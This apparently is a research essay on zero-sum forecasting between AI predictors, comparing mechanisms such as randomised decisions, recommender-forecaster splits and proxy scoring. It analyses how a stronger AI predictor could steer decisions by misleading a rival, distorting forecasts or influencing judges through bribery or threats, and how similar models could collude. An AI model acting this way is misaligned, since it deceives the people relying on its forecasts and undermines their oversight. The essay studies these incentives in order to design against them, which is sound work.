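When two predictors agree, neither can outscore the other, however wrong they both are. Shared errors therefore remove the motive for steering but leave the decision maker misinformed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example. Earlier that year, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems in 2026 at only 5%, and AI then solved one. Two predictors that both reported 0.05 would each have had a squared error of 0.90 but a zero-sum score of zero.

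Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the models work like a single oracle with some noise.

That overstates how alike the two models' forecasts were. Spiro measured errors against what happened, so chance affects both models in the same way. Two forecasters who report roughly 0.5 for every coin toss will have almost perfectly correlated errors, because each toss makes both wrong by about 0.5 in the same direction. The last column below shows how far apart the forecasts themselves were, calculated from Spiro's figures as the square root of the average squared difference.

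| Models | Gap in average squared error | Correlation of errors | Typical difference between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet | 0.022 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.021 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

GPT-4o and Gemini were almost equally accurate on average, yet their forecasts for the same question typically differed by 29 percentage points. Each must have been much more accurate than the other on some questions. Near-equality on a leaderboard is therefore very different from the equal knowledge that Hudson's proof requires.

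Newer models seem to be more alike. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven forecasts gave a squared error only 0.0047 lower than a typical model's. For an equal-weight average, that reduction equals the models' average squared distance from the average forecast, which implies that two models typically differed by about six percentage points on each of the three possible results.

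Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, also found a cluster of similar models. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more. Grok 4 ranked third for accuracy, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination of five forecasts because its errors were less like the others'. Such a model is valuable to someone who averages forecasts, but it would also produce the largest score gaps as a zero-sum rival. The same is true of the different evidence that Li and colleagues gave their models to make their errors less alike.

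Tests with right and wrong answers show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But the best model was right on 90.5% of questions, while on 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 models was right. Another model was therefore right on about five-sixths of the questions the best model missed, though with 15 models some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. So even the best model is not the stronger predictor on every question.

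### Can one model tell where another is wrong?

A predictor can gain by steering only if it knows where its rival's errors are before anyone sees the outcome. Spiro's results suggest that some errors are easy to anticipate. All three models leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o's forecasts were too high by 0.118 on average. A rival that knew this could have copied GPT-4o's forecasts, lowered each by 0.118 (or to zero, if the forecast was smaller than that), and gained at least 0.014 per question.

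A bias that is the same for every action gives a rival no reason to prefer one action to another, but the models' errors varied with the forecast. When a model reported a probability of around 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time. A rival that had learned this could expect larger errors on actions with mid-range forecasts, and would have a reason to steer the decision towards them. It would need only a record of the other model's past forecasts and their outcomes, not better evidence about the actions themselves.

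### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

Most of these comparisons use ordinary questions about future events, but Hudson's method needs conditional predictions. Alexander reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected to have better measurements within months. Parity on ForecastBench may therefore not mean parity on the conditional predictions needed for decisions.

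The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to observe the results of more than one action. Researchers can repeatedly restart the game from a saved position, change one decision and play on. The same method could measure the gap between two predictions on every action, including actions whose results a steering predictor would normally prevent researchers from observing.

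## Which arrangements do not need equal predictors?

An organiser can deal with unequal predictors by making them equal, or by changing the rules so that the gap gives neither a reason to steer. An earlier section described one such rule for a single published forecast, which is to keep the stronger predictor's forecast hidden. Forecasts for separate actions need other methods.

### Making the predictors equal

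Developers can train both predictors together. In 2023, Hudson and his co-authors hoped that two models that started equal would stay equal, because competition would close any small gap between them. But they noted in a later discussion that the initial gap could be large, depending on how developers set up the models.

Training a second model from scratch would roughly double the cost. Instead, the two models could share some of their weights (the numbers a network learns in training), or the second could start from a saved snapshot of the first. Similarity is the aim here because the predictors should be good at the same things, whereas in most safety schemes that set models against each other, it is a concern because similar models may collude. An early snapshot will usually be the weaker predictor, so it needs more training before it can match the first model.

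Using the same model as both predictors removes the gap in knowledge completely. Hudson's theorem then applies with the model's own beliefs in place of the truth. However, the decision maker has no different model to correct the first model's mistakes or add information it lacks. The copies may also reason about each other's choices, and a copy that expects the other to give the same false prediction has little to lose by giving it.

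A commenter on the 2023 proposal suggested giving each copy slightly different inputs. For example, if the model bases its forecasts on 1,000 film ratings, the organiser could alter ten of them at random for each copy. Neither copy would have a predictable advantage, much as with the dropout pair in Hudson's experiment. The proposers liked the idea of training a model against itself, but worried that small changes could have discontinuous effects and that a model would distort its forecasts in anticipation.

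The reasoning about private signals shows how this could happen. Suppose one past rating is equally likely to have been high or low. Film A has a 0.6 chance of pleasing the user if that rating was high and a 0.4 chance if it was low. Everyone knows film B has a 0.55 chance. The decision maker asks only about A and follows the optimistic rule. Each copy has a 1% chance of seeing the rating reversed.

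A copy that sees a low rating believes A's chance is 0.402. If it reports 0.55 or less, its forecast counts only when the other copy has seen a high rating. In that case one of the two ratings must be wrong and A's chance is 0.5, so the copy does best to report 0.5. A 1% chance of an altered input thus moves the forecast by almost ten percentage points. In this example the false forecast doesn't change which film the user watches, but it would mislead anyone who used the forecast for A to train another model.

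Predictors could also close a gap in evidence by exchanging forecasts before the final round, but this gives each a chance to mislead the other, as an earlier section showed.

### Taking every action with some probability

Chen and colleagues, who gave the example of a manager hiring a developer, found a method that works however unequal the forecasters are. The decision maker gives every action some chance, draws one at random and divides the score by the probability of the action drawn. Write φ for an action's probability, and p, w and q for the two reports and the true chance of success. With a zero-sum quadratic score, the stronger predictor expects

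Σ φ × (1/φ) × [(w − q)² − (p − q)²] = Σ [(w − q)² − (p − q)²],

where the sum covers all the actions. The probabilities cancel, so the stronger predictor still wins, but the decision no longer affects how much.

In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the score gaps were 0.01, 0 and 0.09. An honest stronger predictor now expects a score of 0.10, whichever action the decision maker favours. Under the optimistic rule, it could still make C look best by reporting 0.4 for A and slightly more than 0.4 for C. But its error on A would now count, so its expected score would fall to about 0.09.

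The method also works for a single predictor, and predictors don't need to share a prior. According to Wang and Pfeiffer, predictors don't even need to know how likely each action is to be chosen, as long as they trust that every action has some chance.

It also solves the problem of private signals in a single round. A predictor no longer gains by forecasting only for cases where the decision maker is likely to take the action, because the division gives the other cases their full weight. In the example with two signals about A, a predictor with a bad signal would honestly report 1/3. The decision maker could then average the forecasts and choose correctly, except that it would take A 1% of the time when B looked better. The project would succeed about 61.8% of the time, compared with 59.7% in the equilibrium under the optimistic rule. With several rounds, a predictor could still mislead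 its rival early and gain from it later.

#### What a 1% chance costs

Suppose a good action succeeds with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Taking the bad action 1% of the time lowers the average chance of success from 0.9 to 0.892. A company may accept that drop if failure means a late project, but a hospital could hardly accept it if failure means a death.

The organiser must also multiply scores on the bad action by 100. Suppose the weaker predictor gives that action a 0.3 chance of success and the stronger one honestly reports 0.1. When the decision maker takes the action, the stronger predictor gains 8 if it fails and loses 32 if it succeeds. Its average gain from that action is 0.04 per decision, the same as if the decision maker always took the action and the score were unscaled. But the standard deviation is about 1.26 instead of 0.12, so measuring the average gain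 with the same precision takes about 111 times as many decisions.

Relying on arbitrarily small probabilities is a serious problem for training AI because, as Hudson points out, they require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. A model learns nothing from a promise to take a terrible action once in a billion decisions if training ends before anyone takes that action.

In a market that pays money, Chen and colleagues prove that the organiser's possible loss grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. They calculate the lowest probability the organiser can afford to give each action by dividing the largest possible payment, before scaling, by the budget. If that payment is 1 and the budget is 100, every action needs at least a 1% chance. With 100 actions, no probability would be left to favour the best one.

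Wang and Pfeiffer show that trading in securities can move the risk of a large loss from the trader to the organiser. In their numerical example, if the first of two actions has a 1% chance of being chosen, a trader could lose about 143 under the scoring version. If the trader buys securities instead, it can lose at most about 2, but the organiser could lose about 198.

#### Keeping the promise

Predictors must also believe that the decision maker will follow through. Chen and colleagues admit that deliberately risking a slower developer is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager, but they prove that a score can reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If an action has no chance, a forecaster's expected score doesn't depend on its beliefs about that action, so no score can make honesty about the action strictly best.

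Honesty can fail if the decision maker promises each rejected action a 1% chance of being taken but sometimes backs out. In the example with A, B and C, backing out makes the stronger predictor's advantage on C count for less unless C is the favoured action. Under the optimistic rule, the lie described above benefits the predictor who tells it if the decision maker keeps the promise less than about nine times in ten.

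Hudson proves that when predictors have equal knowledge, the decision maker can limit randomisation to a list of actions that he or she would be willing to take. The predictors will then be honest about every action on the list, and nobody has to risk a catastrophe. If one predictor is stronger, the organiser must also divide the scores for each action by the probability of taking it. The stronger predictor then has no reason to care which listed action the decision maker takes, but it may want to get more actions onto the list.

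Suppose the list includes every action that either predictor gives at least a 0.3 chance. One action has a true chance of 0.2, and the weaker predictor reports 0.05. By reporting 0.3, the stronger predictor puts the action on the list and expects to gain 0.0225 − 0.01 = 0.0125. The stronger predictor won't exaggerate by more than its rival's error, so a listed action's true chance can be below 0.3 by at most that error. This limits the harm, but not by much if the weaker predictor badly misjudges a dangerous action.

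### One predictor recommends and the other forecasts

Caspar Oesterheld, who led the work on the bank-run example, suggested giving the two predictors different jobs. One recommends an action, and the decision maker takes it. The organiser pays this predictor in proportion to how good the outcome is. The other forecasts the outcome of that action, and the organiser pays it for accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule.

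Neither predictor gains from the other's mistakes, so a gap in skill gives neither a reason to steer. In the example with A, B and C, a recommender that earns 1 for success expects 0.5 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.4 from C, so it recommends A. The forecaster would prefer B, which is the easiest to predict, but it cannot influence the choice. Oesterheld notes that if the forecaster gave its forecast first to help the recommender, it would again have a reason to mislead.

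The organiser needs to know which predictor is stronger, because a bad recommender can do a lot of damage. For example, a weaker predictor that gave a 0.9 chance of success to an action whose true chance was 0.2 would recommend it over an action with a 0.8 chance. Oesterheld also mentions auctioning the right to make the decision, with the winner earning a share of the result. But an overconfident predictor might win the auction for the same reason that its forecast prevails under the optimistic rule.

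The decision uses only the recommender's evidence. In the example with two private signals, the project would succeed about 60.8% of the time if the decision followed one honest recommender, which is still better than the zero-sum pair did with both signals.

The recommender can also forecast its own chance of success. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payments make a single expert honest about both the best action and its expected value. They compare these payments to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. For a yes/no outcome, one suitable payment is

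py − p²/2 = ½[−(p − y)² + y],

which is half the sum of the quadratic score and a bonus of 1 for success. An honest expert expects q²/2, so it earns most by recommending the action most likely to succeed. The bonus outweighs the expert's preference for predictable failures.

With more than two possible outcomes, a second predictor is more useful. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment can give a lone expert a strict incentive to be honest about anything more than the expected value of its recommendation without undermining the recommendation. Rewarding the expert for accuracy would make it prefer predictable actions again. A separate forecaster can safely receive this reward because it can't change the recommendation.

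#### Who puts a value on the outcome?

Rewarding the recommender means putting a number on the outcome, which Hudson wants to avoid. He argues that if people could write down the right numbers in advance, they could train an AI to maximise them and wouldn't need predictions. If a person supplies the number afterwards, the recommender gains from any action that influences that person's judgement, including bribery or threats.

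Oesterheld replied that his method doesn't require anyone to specify values in advance, because the decision maker only has to judge the one outcome that happens. Under zero-sum scoring, the decision maker has to compare whole probability distributions. Oesterheld thinks this is much harder and may give predictors more opportunity to deceive. He accepted that zero-sum scoring suits a wider range of preferences, since his method works only for someone who wants the highest expected value, but he considered this a minor advantage.

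The disagreement matters most when an action can make a failure look like a success. Suppose one way of running a project persuades the manager to approve unfinished work. A recommender rewarded for approvals would favour that approach. Two equally informed predictors would have no stake in the approval, and if the manager also asked about the state of the work, their forecasts would show in advance that it would be unfinished. Hudson's objection is therefore strong for AI systems that can influence their judges, but much weaker when anyone can check the result, such as whether a machine works.

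#### Why zero-sum scores can't reward failure safely

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider several experts with private evidence. They assume that the decision maker always takes the action with the highest expected value given all the evidence, and that an expert's evidence could support any belief about the actions. Under those conditions, no expert may profit from the project's failure.

The zero-sum quadratic score breaks this rule. For a yes/no outcome it equals

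w² − p² + 2y(p − w),

so the predictor with the lower forecast does better if the project fails. Changing the zero-sum score doesn't help if the conditions hold for both predictors. If one predictor's payment rises with success, its rival's must fall, so the only way to satisfy the rule is to make both payments independent of the outcome.

This supports Hudson's doubt that any scoring and decision rule can make predictors with private evidence report honestly. It doesn't rule out a solution for more limited kinds of evidence, or for a decision maker who randomises.

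### Scoring forecasts against a signal

An organiser can reward useful forecasts without scoring them against the outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose that the decision maker keep some evidence private, such as a test result, and ask the predictors to forecast it. The organiser scores the forecasts against this proxy signal. The decision maker can then always take the action that looks best, because the score doesn't depend on which action they take.

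Suppose the decision maker has a test of action A that is right two times in three. A predictor that gives A a chance q of success expects a good test result with probability

(2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = 1/3 + q/3.

If the predictor believes A has a 2/3 chance, it reports 5/9. The decision maker can recover 2/3 from 5/9, then take the actual test result into account.

A stronger predictor still beats its rival under a zero-sum version of this score. All differences between forecasts shrink to a third of their size, so a quadratic gap of 0.09 becomes 0.01. But the stronger predictor earns that 0.01 whatever the decision maker does, so it has no reason to steer the decision. However, smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from luck.

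If the decision maker has no test, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest getting the signal from an adviser who receives a share of the result. Another option is to ask two agents for their signals and reward them for agreeing, with a penalty based on past tasks to discourage them from always giving the same answer. In both cases, those who supply the signal must not collude with the forecasters. An organiser with only two predictors could use one as the adviser, but would have only one to make forecasts.

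The method assumes that the decision maker's signal and the agents' signals are equally reliable, and independent once the truth is known. A stronger predictor may break this assumption by foreseeing the test's mistakes. Suppose A has only a 0.2 chance of success, but a predictor knows that a fault in the test gives it a 0.6 chance of a good result. The predictor honestly reports 0.6, because the score rewards accurate forecasts of the test. The decision maker, unaware of the fault, works backwards from that report and wrongly concludes that A has a 0.8 chance of success.

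Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method in a simulation with three learning agents and a decision maker choosing between two actions. Each received a signal, correct two times in three, about one of the actions. The agents forecast the decision maker's signal in turn, under a quadratic market scoring rule. The decision maker also learned how to use the forecasts, and after about 5 million steps its choices were as good as those of a Bayesian model that saw every signal.

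The result shows that agents can learn to pool evidence even when their rewards do not come from randomised decisions. It reveals little about unequal predictors, because all the signals were equally reliable and no agent could foresee errors in the decision maker's signal.

### Why a handicap doesn't help

An organiser can make the contest closer by taking points from the stronger predictor, but this need not change which action that predictor prefers. In the example with A, B and C, if the organiser subtracts 0.05 from the stronger predictor's score on every action, that predictor still gains 0.08 more from C than from A. Halving its score reduces the difference to 0.04, but C still gives it the highest score.

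A handicap removes the incentive only if it matches the rival's squared error on each action, which is 0.01 for A, zero for B and 0.09 for C. The organiser would have to know the true probabilities in advance to set it, which would make the predictors unnecessary.

Boutilier studied a similar problem in which an expert has an interest in the decision. He proposed a "compensation rule" to offset that interest. The rule assumes that the decision maker knows exactly what the expert stands to gain. In zero-sum forecasting, the stronger predictor gains from its rival's errors, which the decision maker doesn't know.

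The organiser could estimate those errors from past forecasts, which would help with a regular bias but not with an unusual mistake about one action. It could also subtract the predictors' squared disagreement, (p − w)², from the stronger one's score. If the stronger predictor reported honestly, this would cancel its gain on every action. But it can reduce the penalty by moving its report towards its rival's, and its best report is halfway between the truth and the rival's forecast. For C it would report 0.25 instead of 0.4 and still expect to gain 0.045, half its gain without the penalty. The penalty would therefore make the forecast less accurate without removing the preference for C.

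### The designs compared

| Design | Main assumption | Main cost | Remaining incentive to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training two models together | They stay level on every action | Up to twice the training cost | Depends on the gaps that remain |
| Running one model twice | The copies don't coordinate | Shared mistakes and no second source of knowledge | None with identical inputs; altered inputs can distort forecasts |
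| Randomising over all actions and dividing the score by the probability | Predictors believe that the decision maker will take even bad actions | Occasional bad actions and very variable scores | None in a single round |
| Randomising over acceptable actions and dividing the score by the probability | The forecasts identify unacceptable actions well enough | Variable scores and no reliable forecasts for excluded actions | The stronger predictor may exaggerate to get an action onto the list |
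| One recommender and one forecaster | Someone can judge the outcome, and the predictors don't collude | The decision uses only one predictor's evidence | None from the skill gap, but the recommender may favour actions that influence the judge |
| Forecasting a proxy signal | Signals are equally reliable and independent once the truth is known | The decision maker needs a private signal | None through the decision, but forecasts can reproduce the signal's errors |
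| Fixed handicap | The rival's error is the same on every action | Requires an estimate of that error | Unchanged when the errors differ |
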